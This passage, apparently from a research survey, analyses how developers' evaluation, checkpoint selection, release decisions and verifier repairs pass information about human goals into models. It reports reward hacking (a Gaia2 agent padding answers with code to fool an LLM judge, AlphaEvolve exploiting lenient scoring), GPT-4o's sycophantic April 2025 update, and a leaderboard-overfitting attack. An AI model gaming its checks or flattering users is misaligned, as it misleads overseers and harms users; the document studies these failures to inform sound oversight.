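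In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether short descriptions explain this. They used AI agents because, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory. One agent, the explorer, improved a model over many attempts, guided by its score on a validation set, which is a group of examples used to compare candidates. Another agent condensed the explorer's strategy into at most 32 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from that message and the training data. Across eight tasks, the explorers produced 41 record-setting versions. On 38 of them, the fresh agents beat the explorer's score or came within 5 percent of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a message holds at most about 530 bits, which is close to Arora and Zhang's figures.

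The explorers also needed little feedback. They did at least as well when told only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. If the first attempt counts as an improvement, seven improvements can be placed among 50 attempts in about 14 million ways, so 24 bits can record everything an explorer had learned from the validation set by the seventh improvement.

To see whether the test could fail, Bertran and colleagues also gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score by any means. Of 102 versions, 38 scored more than 10 percent better on the validation set than on data nobody had used. The fresh agents, now given 128 tokens, could not reproduce the inflated score of any of the 38, because a message that short can describe a strategy but cannot hold the answers to thousands of validation examples. They also failed to match the scores of 6 of the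 other 64.

Noisy evaluation can look like overfitting. In earlier experiments with AI agents in Kaggle contests, choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, attribute this gap to unreliable evaluation. When they used the same data split throughout, hid the labels from the agents, and kept a separate set for the final choice, their system continued to improve between 24 and 72 hours of search.

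Much larger distortions occur when the test questions themselves leak. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote problems from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with new numbers and wording but the same underlying computation. The average accuracy of 16 leading models fell from 84.46 to 70.25 percent. Accuracy barely changed on rewritten versions of an easy, widely circulated benchmark and of a hard, little-known one, so Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to familiarity with the original problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers after pre-training alone. A model can learn far more about a test by training on its questions than through developers' reactions to its scores.

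Developers can also inflate a score by testing many versions and publishing the best. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public votes on pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 versions that Meta tested there privately before releasing Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which purely by chance scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem when developers use benchmark questions to search for the best prompt and then report that prompt's score.

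The reassuring results come mostly from settings with a single score, possibly because researchers respond mainly to clear new records, which are rare and so reveal little. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. With k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k. Once the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the test set must grow with √k.

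Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the risk with an attack on four language model benchmarks. Their program generated thousands of random rules for passing each question to one of two existing models, then combined rules that had done well. When the program received detailed results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten in every respect, the combined rule took first place on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95 percent of trials. When it received a result only if a submission set a new record for overall score, this happened in 49 percent. They leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A person who reads a model's programs notices speed, style, comments and much else at once, so evidence from single-score leaderboards is a weak guide to how much her reading reveals.

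### From test sets to people's judgements

The description-length argument extends to human goals if people's judgements replace the test set. This step is an inference, because Dwork and colleagues, like Arora and Zhang, prove their results only for data.

Let the expert fall asleep when the starting setup W is complete, before anyone has reacted to a result. When he wakes, he receives a message of k bits and rebuilds the model. Write G, as before, for what people want, B for what the expert already knew about people, and M′ for the model he builds. The message is his only news about G, so

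I(G; M′ | W, B) ≤ k.

For the company's date program, the message might read: "Halve the update size. Hide the test file and draw new dates for each grading. Keep seed 3, step 400." That is 101 characters, or about 100 bits at Arora and Zhang's rate of one bit per character. This limit overstates how much the message reveals about the company's goals, because most of the message concerns what makes training work. For example, halving the update size kept a run from collapsing, which any company would have wanted.

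The message has to include the seed. Arora and Zhang could leave it out because they only needed the expert to match a test score, which most seeds would do. But if the engineer kept seed 3 for its readable style, a rebuilt model with the same score and a different style has lost the information at issue. The expert must therefore reproduce every trait that could reveal what people wanted, and nobody has a complete list of those traits. Bertran and colleagues note a related gap in their own method, whose guarantee covers the rebuilt model but not the original. If the original learned something about its judges that the message omits, the count does not include it.

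A more serious weakness is that B costs nothing. An expert who has never heard of batch normalization needs about 100 bits to learn it, but one who knows it needs only the name, which is 19 characters long. The same holds for ideas about people. "Write code that a tired colleague can follow" takes about 45 bits, yet someone who acts on it draws on a lifetime of knowing colleagues and being tired. If he turns that knowledge into a scoring program or a set of examples, the model could absorb far more than 45 bits about people. The chain rule separates the two amounts:

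I(G, B; M′ | W) = I(B; M′ | W) + I(G; M′ | W, B) ≤ I(B; M′ | W) + k.

The message length limits only the last term.

In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, one 64-token message told the fresh agent to start from DistilBERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of human writing, when the task was to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. With that name alone, the agent could use all of the model's parameters. Even with an empty message, fresh agents reached 91.1 percent accuracy on this task, about the same as the explorer's first attempt.

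For a system that should know little about people, the message should therefore go to an expert who knows no more about people than the starting setup contains. This expert couldn't use the phrase "a tired colleague", so the researcher would have to send the exact changes to the files, including the full code of every patch, and the length of that code would matter a great deal. This raises k, but all the human knowledge involved is counted. If the system instead began as a model trained on human text, W already contains the concept of a tired colleague, and a short message is enough to point to it.

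One of the eight tasks in Bertran and colleagues' study used people's judgements as its test. The explorer trained a model to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, and used 5,000 of these preferences for validation. Fresh agents reproduced all four record-setting versions from 32 tokens. But they also had the training set of 160,000 preferences, and the model got most of its information about human taste from that set. The 32 tokens therefore limit only how much the explorer had learned from the 5,000 validation preferences.

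## How runs and checkpoints are chosen, and how release is decided

Few developers publish what they changed in the middle of training. The fullest records come from projects that release their data, code and logs along with the model, and most of these records cover pre-training. In this stage, a program does all the scoring, without a verifier, by comparing the model's prediction with the actual next word. Developers watch the average error, called the loss, and a set of test scores, and they step in when something looks wrong.

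### Changes in the middle of a run

Marin, a lab that develops its models in public, kept one of the most detailed records. Its retrospective covers the training of a 32-billion-parameter model on about 6.4 trillion tokens of text. The team intervened eleven times after training started, counting changes that took effect together as one.

| Step | What the team changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 | Fewer processors and slightly smaller batches of text | Hardware shortage |
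| 21,010 | Move to reserved processors, original batch size | Hardware shortage |
| 56,400 | Tighter limit on the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update | Loss spikes |
| 72,200 | Limit on unusually large updates | Loss spikes |
| Before 80,000 | Skipping of unusually large updates | Loss spikes |
| 80,000 | Restart with a reconstructed record of past updates (abandoned) | Loss spikes |
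| 80,000 | Restart with a different update method (abandoned) | Loss spikes |
| 80,000 | Restart with a modified network | Loss spikes |
| 160,000 | Start of the final phase (abandoned) | One full pass through the main data |
| 160,000 | New start of the final phase, with better shuffling and other maths data | Faults in the first attempt |
| 174,000 | Additional Python code in the data | Unstated |

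The spikes were sudden jumps in the loss. Outsiders who followed the public logs disagreed about the spikes, and some told the team that the run was doomed. The team continued because the model recovered quickly each time and, as Marin wrote in a log of the problem, was well ahead of the lab's earlier models for the same amount of computation. None of the three limits on updates stopped the spikes, and the team accidentally switched one off for several thousand steps.

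At step 80,000 the spikes became unmanageable. The first restart was stable for a few thousand steps, and in the second the loss eventually began to climb. For the third, the team added QK-Norm, which rescales signals in the part of the network that relates words to one another. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared. The team had considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out because a smaller model had trained smoothly without it.

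In the final phase of training, called the cooldown, developers gradually shrink the updates to the model and usually add better data. The Marin team discarded its first cooldown, which took 32,000 steps and just over a trillion tokens. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, was about 22 points below that of the weakest comparable model. Questions from the test had slipped into the training data in a different format, which made the model worse at the test's own format. A lasting shift in the loss also pointed to badly shuffled data. After the second cooldown, the model scored 69.1 percent on GSM8K instead of 54.7, and 42.7 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, instead of 29.3.

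Eight of the eleven changes dealt with hardware problems or spikes, which almost any developer would want to fix, so they reveal little about this lab's particular goals. The new maths and code data reveal more, since a lab that wanted a model for writing poetry would have had less reason to add them. Even so, the team replaced the maths data because of a bad test score. The three abandoned attempts left nothing in the released parameters, so they could influence the model only through what the team did next.

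The available resources can affect a run even more directly. Marin trained an earlier model, with 8 billion parameters, in five phases that nobody had planned. The team enlarged the batches when it gained access to bigger hardware, began a cooldown when its main data set was running out, resumed full training when it found it had more time, and started a second cooldown when time ran short. An observer who knew the supply of data, machines and time could have predicted most of these changes without knowing anything about the lab's goals.

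At least one choice was a matter of taste. In short trials, the best results came from a mixture with 15 percent FLAN, a collection of tasks written in fixed templates. The team still left FLAN out of the first cooldown because its repetitive templates looked suspicious. Choosing by test scores alone would not have led to that decision. When the team later added FLAN in a side experiment, the scores did not improve.

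Some of the most expensive decisions are responses to bugs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the making of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens of text. Its developers restarted the run after the first trillion tokens. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the model had performed below expectations because the processors that shared its layers all used the same random seed, when each should have had its own.

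Hugging Face also recommends that developers change a training recipe only if a test shows that the change improves the abilities they are aiming for, or brings another benefit, such as speed, without lowering performance beyond an acceptable limit. If developers fix those abilities and the limit beforehand, they add information about their goals only when they depart from this rule, for example by relaxing the limit because they like a result.

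### Trading one ability for another

*Olmo 3* documents a model's whole path from pre-training to release, and some of the developers' decisions express goals. For the middle stage of pre-training, they tried five mixtures of data in turn, and tested two lopsided mixtures for comparison. A model trained on the lopsided mixture heavy in maths, code and worked reasoning scored 60.8 on maths tests, against 57.3 for the fifth mixture, but only 69.6 against 77.4 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology. The developers kept the fifth mixture because they considered it a healthy balance. Given the same figures, a developer who wanted only a maths assistant could have chosen the maths-heavy mixture.

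The developers made another trade-off when they extended the model to read longer documents. In an early trial, a mixture with 66 percent long documents lowered scores on ordinary tests by 2.5 points, and one with 34 percent lowered them by only 0.8. They chose the 34 percent mixture. The larger model's maths score still fell by about 8 points during this stage, which they accepted in return for a model that could handle texts eight times as long.

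Other choices were determined by limited resources. The developers worked out their mixture of reinforcement learning problems on the smaller model and reused it for the larger one because they lacked the time and computing power to repeat the work. They first released the larger model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. They then continued their best run for another 21 days and stopped at step 2,300, when they reached the limit of their computing resources. Scores had not yet levelled off, so with more computing power they would probably have released a later checkpoint.

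### Averaging checkpoints

A developer can also create a new candidate by averaging the parameters of several checkpoints. The Olmo 3 developers ran the middle stage of the larger model twice with different seeds. The average of the two models scored at least 1.6 points higher on maths than either one, so the developers continued from the average. After the long-document stage, they averaged the last three checkpoints of a single run. Early trials on the smaller model had shown no similar gain, and for that model they used a single run from the middle stage.

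Averaging checkpoints raises the limit on how much a developer's choice can reveal. If she can keep any one of eight checkpoints or average any group of them with equal weights, she has 255 options, and the limit rises from 3 bits to 8. Allowing unequal weights would raise it further. The actual figure can be far lower. A developer choosing among two runs and their average has three options, so her choice reveals at most 1.6 bits.

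The developers' own impressions helped decide between checkpoints later, when the model learned to imitate worked examples. They trained the larger model with four different update sizes in parallel, which took 36 hours, and spent about another 12 hours evaluating, averaging and confirming checkpoints. They identified the best candidates by test score, then asked each one a series of informal questions, which they call "vibe-tests", and used their impressions in the final selection. They chose a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different update sizes. They used vibe-tests again after the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer better answers to worse ones.

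The developers could use these tests to choose between candidates based on the candidates' manner. They did not run a few other tests on the model until its release, so those tests could not influence any choice. They had reserved them to check whether the gains extended beyond the tests that had guided development.

### What candidates with similar scores differ in

The developers' impressions can affect the choice between candidates with the same score only if those candidates behave differently. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined how much models differ when only the seed changes. Their 50 pre-training runs covered ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All runs used the same text and settings. The seed determined the initial parameters and how the procedure shuffled and grouped the documents.

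Within each size, the accuracy of the finished models was generally similar. The researchers also checked whether the models gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of questions on which two models agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Models with different seeds reached about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

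For questions with four options and answers spread evenly among them, chance agreement is 25 percent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5 percent of questions. Even with nearly the same score, they would answer three questions in eight differently. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, because the models are small and often wrong, and larger models may agree more. But a developer who looks only at average accuracy would see the models as nearly tied and miss how often their answers differ.

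The models' internal representations of grammar and meaning remained similar across seeds. Measures of gender bias varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to unreliable tests and do not conclude that some seeds produce more biased models. Anyone who chooses a seed because it seems less biased may therefore be responding to little more than noise.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one task. Both were of the largest size, and they were the only runs with loss spikes. Discarding them would reveal almost nothing about human goals, but choosing among the other eight seeds of that size could reveal up to 3 bits, depending on what the developer looked at.

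Runs of larger models can also score close to each other. The two middle-stage runs of the larger Olmo 3 model finished within 1.5 points of each other on each of five groups of tests. Scores can differ much more between seeds in reinforcement learning, as Mao and colleagues showed in their runs with random rewards.

A setting can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. While Marin's smaller model was training, an engineer worried that progress was too slow and doubled the length of the periodic cooldowns. The loss fell on texts that resembled the training data but rose on several others, including collections from Reddit and Twitter. The team eventually found that some test texts always ended in a space, while the training texts did not, and that the longer cooldowns had made the model better at learning that difference.

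### Choosing among snapshots of one model

Checkpoints from different stages of training often have different strengths. The Olmo 3 developers published scores for three checkpoints of their smaller reasoning model: after training to imitate examples, after training to prefer better answers, and after reinforcement learning. They released the third as the final model.

| Test | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
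|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| Competition maths, 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Programming (HumanEvalPlus) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

The final model beat the second snapshot on 13 of 17 tests, with its largest gains in following precise instructions. The second snapshot was ahead by 1 to 3 points on the other four. Each figure is the average of three evaluations, so the smallest gaps may still be noise.

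A developer who wanted good results on every measure would have released the final snapshot, and so would one who cared most about instructions. A company that wanted a model only for science questions might have preferred the second one. The choice therefore rules out some goals but can't distinguish between the many that favour the same snapshot.

### Selecting by votes

On a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, strangers vote on which version is best. Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private versions of Meta's models there. Choosing the most popular of 27 can convey up to 4.8 bits of information, mostly about what appeals to voters in a brief comparison. If voters prefer a friendly tone or long answers, the selection favors versions with those traits, whether or not the company shares the preference.

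Luck also affects which version scores highest. The 17-point gap between Singh, Nan and colleagues' two identical models suggests random variation with a standard deviation of about 12 points, though a single pair gives only a rough estimate. With that much variation, the top score among 27 equally good versions would exceed the true value by about 24 points on average.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

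After its decision to release an update to GPT-4o went wrong, OpenAI described that decision in unusual detail. Unlike a system trained only against verifiers, GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, had learned partly from human feedback. Most of its information about what people like came from training rather than from the release decision. But developers of both kinds of system have to choose a candidate and decide whether it is ready, and few companies have explained how.

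There were warning signs before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

According to the version of the investigation in the Khaleej Times, engineers created many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and ran A/B tests on them, in which different groups of users receive different versions. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day when they had that version.

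OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the evidence the company normally gathers before a release:

- automated tests of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness
- safety evaluations, which could block a release and mostly concerned harm by malicious users
- hands-on trials by experienced staff, informally called "vibe checks"
- A/B tests, which record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use

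The update generally did well in automated tests and A/B tests. None of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that some worried about its changed tone and style, but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to the news site The Decoder's summary of the newspaper investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Both accounts agree that people who had used the model closely had reservations, and that the company released it anyway.

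OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results solely because of testers' subjective impressions. It released the update because users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and ended the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

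The training had made flattery more likely. Each update combines many adjustments that engineers first test separately. This one included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the A/B tests had a similar bias to the training and were unlikely to reveal it.

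Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the favourable numbers prevailed over the testers because researchers are used to improving what they can measure, and relying on impressions feels risky to them. Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release. With so many, it is easy to believe that they cover everything important. He adds that the new model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. If so, the numbers were accurate but measured the wrong thing.

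The Decoder offers a less charitable explanation, that management put engagement first. Lambert doubts this, because people who shape model behaviour at several companies had told him they weren't concerned with keeping users engaged. The two explanations are partly compatible, because OpenAI's A/B tests recorded patterns of use, and a version that brought people back more often could win even if nobody had trained it to do so.

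OpenAI's stated goal differed from what its users approved of. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The expert testers knew the document well, and their unease reflected this goal better than the A/B tests did. The final choice mainly reflected the approval of a small group of users over a short period. It also carried very little information. If engineers had created 32 candidates, selecting one would have carried at most 5 bits, and deciding whether to release it at most 1 more.

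When OpenAI withdrew the update, it could quickly return only to a version it already had. The Decoder reports that the restored March version had problems with sycophancy too. People can reject a model quickly but may need new training to get a better one.

OpenAI then changed how it makes these decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still a form of approval but may be harder to win through flattery. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned trials with volunteers before some launches. It also decided that problems with personality, honesty or reliability could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.

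These changes affect the flow of information differently. A sycophancy test with a fixed passing score becomes part of the setup for the next model. Testers who can stop a release because something feels wrong can convey information that no existing test measures, up to 1 bit for each candidate they accept or reject.

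## Writing and repairing the verifier

OpenAI's testers could only accept or reject a candidate, but a developer who grades with a program can also rewrite part of that program. She usually does this after a model has earned a high score without doing the task. Each repair adds human-written text to the training setup.

### The repair cycle

The engineer at the payroll company has hidden the test file and restarted training. Her verifier still accepts answers that are off by one day, because she once worried about time zones. On Tuesday 71 percent of the programs pass, and by Thursday 96 percent do. She then works through these steps:

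1. She notices the jump. Until Tuesday the figure had risen by a point or two a day.
2. She reads thirty of the passing programs and finds that most of them ignore leap years.
3. She judges that these programs do not do the task, since a payslip that is a day short is wrong.
4. She looks for the gap in the verifier. No two dates in her tests are more than three years apart, so a program that ignores leap years is never off by more than one day, and the tolerance hides the error.
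5. She patches the verifier so that an answer has to match exactly.
6. She restarts training from a checkpoint saved before the jump and watches the score again.

The cycle can fail at any step. If the score had risen slowly over a month, she might never have looked. Reading a sample can also miss rare exploits. If 5 percent of the passing programs use a trick, a sample of thirty will include none of them about one time in five. If 1 percent use it, that happens about three times in four.

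### Why a patch can carry more than a selection

When the engineer picks one of 160 checkpoints, her choice carries at most 7.3 bits of information. At Arora and Zhang's rate of one bit per character, a patch to the verifier can exceed that with eight characters, and a 300-character patch can carry up to 300 bits. She can also use a patch to require a trait that no candidate has yet, whereas selection limits her to traits that some run developed.

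A patch also states part of what its writer meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a written reward is only an observation about what its designer wants. She had certain situations in mind when she wrote it, and it may give bad results in others. An observer should therefore ask which goals would have led someone to write this reward for those situations. In symbols,

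P(G | R, E) ∝ P(R | G, E) · P(G),

where R is the reward, E the situations the designer was thinking of, and G what she wants.

The same reasoning applies to a patch. Suppose an outsider considers it equally likely that the company runs payrolls or plans holidays. He thinks a payroll company would remove the one-day tolerance nine times in ten, and a holiday planner three times in ten. When he sees the patch, his probability for payroll rises from 50 to 75 percent. On average, learning whether the company removed the tolerance gives him about 0.3 bits of information about which kind of company it is, regardless of the patch's length.

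A patch to the verifier affects the model only through the rewards. If no program does what the patch forbids, every attempt gets the same score as before, and training with the same random draws would produce an identical model. A patch that changes scores may change thousands of them, but by the data-processing inequality, those changes cannot carry more information about the company than the patch itself contains.

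### Gaia2: an answer that confused the judge

In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent operates a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chat and a calendar. Human annotators wrote down the actions that solve each task. The verifier compares these with the agent's actions, counting only those that change something, such as sending a message. Some details must match exactly, for example which email the agent answers. For free text, a language model judges whether two messages are equivalent. Where a task sets a delay, the agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

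The researchers also used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, only the final message to the user counts, so the reward depended heavily on the judge's verdict on that message. The agent learned to fill it with increasingly complicated code, which the judge accepted even though it gave the user no information. Froger and colleagues noticed this during their training experiments and stopped it by having the judge also check the message's style, with the same check for every task.

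This repair shows that people want answers to look like ordinary messages. Almost any developer of an assistant would agree, so the decision to add the check reveals little about this team. But the check works only because the judge, a language model, had already learned from human writing what an ordinary message looks like. The short instruction therefore brought the model's whole notion of acceptable style into the reward, which makes this kind of patch riskier than its length suggests for a system that should know little about people.

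The researchers also tested the verifier, first by altering the annotated solutions in ways that should or should not change its verdicts. Such tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated. They then labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier's verdicts matched the labels 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the attempts it accepted were real successes. A simpler verifier, which gave a language model all the criteria at once, matched the labels 72 percent of the time, and nearly half of the attempts it accepted were failures.

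### AlphaEvolve: conditions that the scoring only approximated

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by improving programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs the result and returns a score, and the better programs become the starting point for the next proposals. The user normally supplies the evaluator. The search changes the programs but not the language model's parameters, so whatever people add to the scoring is reflected in the programs.

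Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the setup. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the researchers, wrote in a blog post (reproduced as *math discovery at scale*) that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding such loopholes. Some of its proposals were degenerate cases, and others exploited scoring that was too lenient with approximate solutions.

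One source of loopholes was the checking of conditions that must hold everywhere. A problem may require a function to be positive at every point between 0 and 1, but a simple program can test only finitely many points. Suppose it tests every hundredth. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at each of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes although it is negative half the time. A stricter verifier can also limit how steep the function may be. If its slope never exceeds L and the tested points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most

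L · h / 2

below the lowest tested value. With a slope of at most 10 and a spacing of 0.01, a value above 0.05 at every tested point guarantees that the function is positive throughout.

The problem had asked for a positive function from the start, and the first version of the code failed to express that, so such a repair adds no information about what the mathematicians wanted. Other repairs do depend on what they want. Georgiev and colleagues report that the search sometimes drifted towards stable but trivial solutions, and somebody has to decide what counts as interesting in order to exclude those.

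A third kind of change only helps the search. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, the researchers used a score based on the distances between cylinders instead of the number that touched, because it reflected small improvements and made the search faster and more successful.

It can be hard to tell from a patch which of these purposes it served. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, discusses a score made up of several weighted parts. If the search raises one part and neglects the rest, the guide recommends lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs. The final weight may then reflect how much the user cares about that part, or only which value stopped the search from neglecting the others.

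### DeepSeek-R1: reasoning that people found hard to read

In the third case, the model had not cheated. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, says that the model's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The researchers also wanted readable reasoning, which neither reward measured.

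For the next model, R1, they started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

They added the language reward directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose a model makes four attempts at one question, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two attempts are correct, but one of those mixes two languages equally. The other three attempts use only the target language. Without the language reward, Group Relative Policy Optimization assigns +1 to both correct attempts and −1 to both wrong ones. With it, the totals are 2, 1.5, 1 and 1, which become +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The mixed attempt still scores above average, but training reinforces it much less.

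DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, that also mixed languages. Without the reward, the model mixed languages steadily more as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable, maths performance was comparable, and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the drop in coding performance because people prefer reasoning they can read.

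The formula reveals more about its writers than most patches do. It slightly lowered test scores, so a developer who cared only about scores would have had no reason to add it. *Think Natively* (2025) found a similar conflict in a model trained to reason in several languages. When the researchers removed its language reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English.

Rewarding a behaviour does not guarantee that the model will adopt it. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixes languages despite being trained with a reward for language consistency. In the paper's experiments, models also did significantly better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese script, so a user who wants right answers may be better off with reasoning in another language.

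DeepSeek made another repair by limiting how long it trained with a reward model. For general questions it used a reward model that imitated judgements of helpfulness. In one experiment the score from this model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. If it chose among multiples of 100, that decision carries at most 4.1 bits of information. For maths, code and logic it avoided reward models, because the model being trained learns to exploit them in large-scale training and retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute.

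### Forty patches

Suppose the payroll company writes 40 patches over a year, each 300 characters long. At one bit per character they can carry at most

40 × 300 × 1 = 12,000 bits.

This is more than 300 times the limit of 36.6 bits for five rounds of choosing among 160 checkpoints. Without compression, the same characters would take 96,000 bits.

How much of this is about the company's goals depends on what the patches do. An invented but plausible division looks like this:

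| What the patches deal with | Patches | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Access to files and leaked answers | 14 | 4,200 |
| Crashes, time limits and hardware | 9 | 2,700 |
| Number formats and tolerances | 8 | 2,400 |
| Missing test cases, such as leap years | 6 | 1,800 |
| Readable, maintainable code | 3 | 900 |

The repairs that the developers of Maco-RL and MiMo-V2.6 reported, such as deleting version histories and closing leaks, belong in the first row. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* gives a similar impression of what evaluators contain. It recommends checking whether a program's syntax is valid, how long it takes to compile and whether it suits the available infrastructure. It also recommends checking code quality, security and legal compliance, which depend more on what an organisation wants, and then testing whether the program is correct.

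Even the 900 bits in the last row mostly reflect coding style, because an engineer who knows exactly what the company wants can still name her variables and arrange her code in many ways. Suppose a readability patch penalizes long functions. She chose this trait from perhaps 32 candidates, the maximum length from 16 values and the size of the penalty from 8. These choices carry at most 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 bits, so the three patches carry at most 36.

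If an outsider would have expected 19 companies in 20 to make each of the other 37 patches, each decision to do so carries at most 0.29 bits, or about 11 bits for all 37. On these assumptions, roughly 47 of the 12,000 bits (about 0.4 percent) could be about the company's goals.

A colleague might learn much more from the engineer's comments in the code. She may have written beside the exact-match rule that staff complain when their pay is a day short. But the comment does not change any score, so it cannot affect the model unless the model can read the verifier's code.

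These estimates do not cover patches like the one in Gaia2, which draw on a language model's knowledge of people.

### Fitting the reward to the algorithm

Researchers repaired rewards by trial and error long before they trained language models this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes correspondence with researchers who had used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. These researchers explained how they had designed the reward for eight publications, and in every case they had kept adjusting it until the algorithm learned to drive satisfactorily. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 percent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

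Booth and colleagues examined the results in a small game where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents achieved the real goal. Then they changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward, agents earned a total score between 5,000 and 20,000 when the algorithm gave later rewards nearly full weight, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when it discounted them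 more.

In the second part of the study, 30 experts had an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and they tried about four rewards on average. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have worked, but 97 percent of the experts added something to guide the agent. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Those 15 had fitted the reward to the algorithm or settings they were using.

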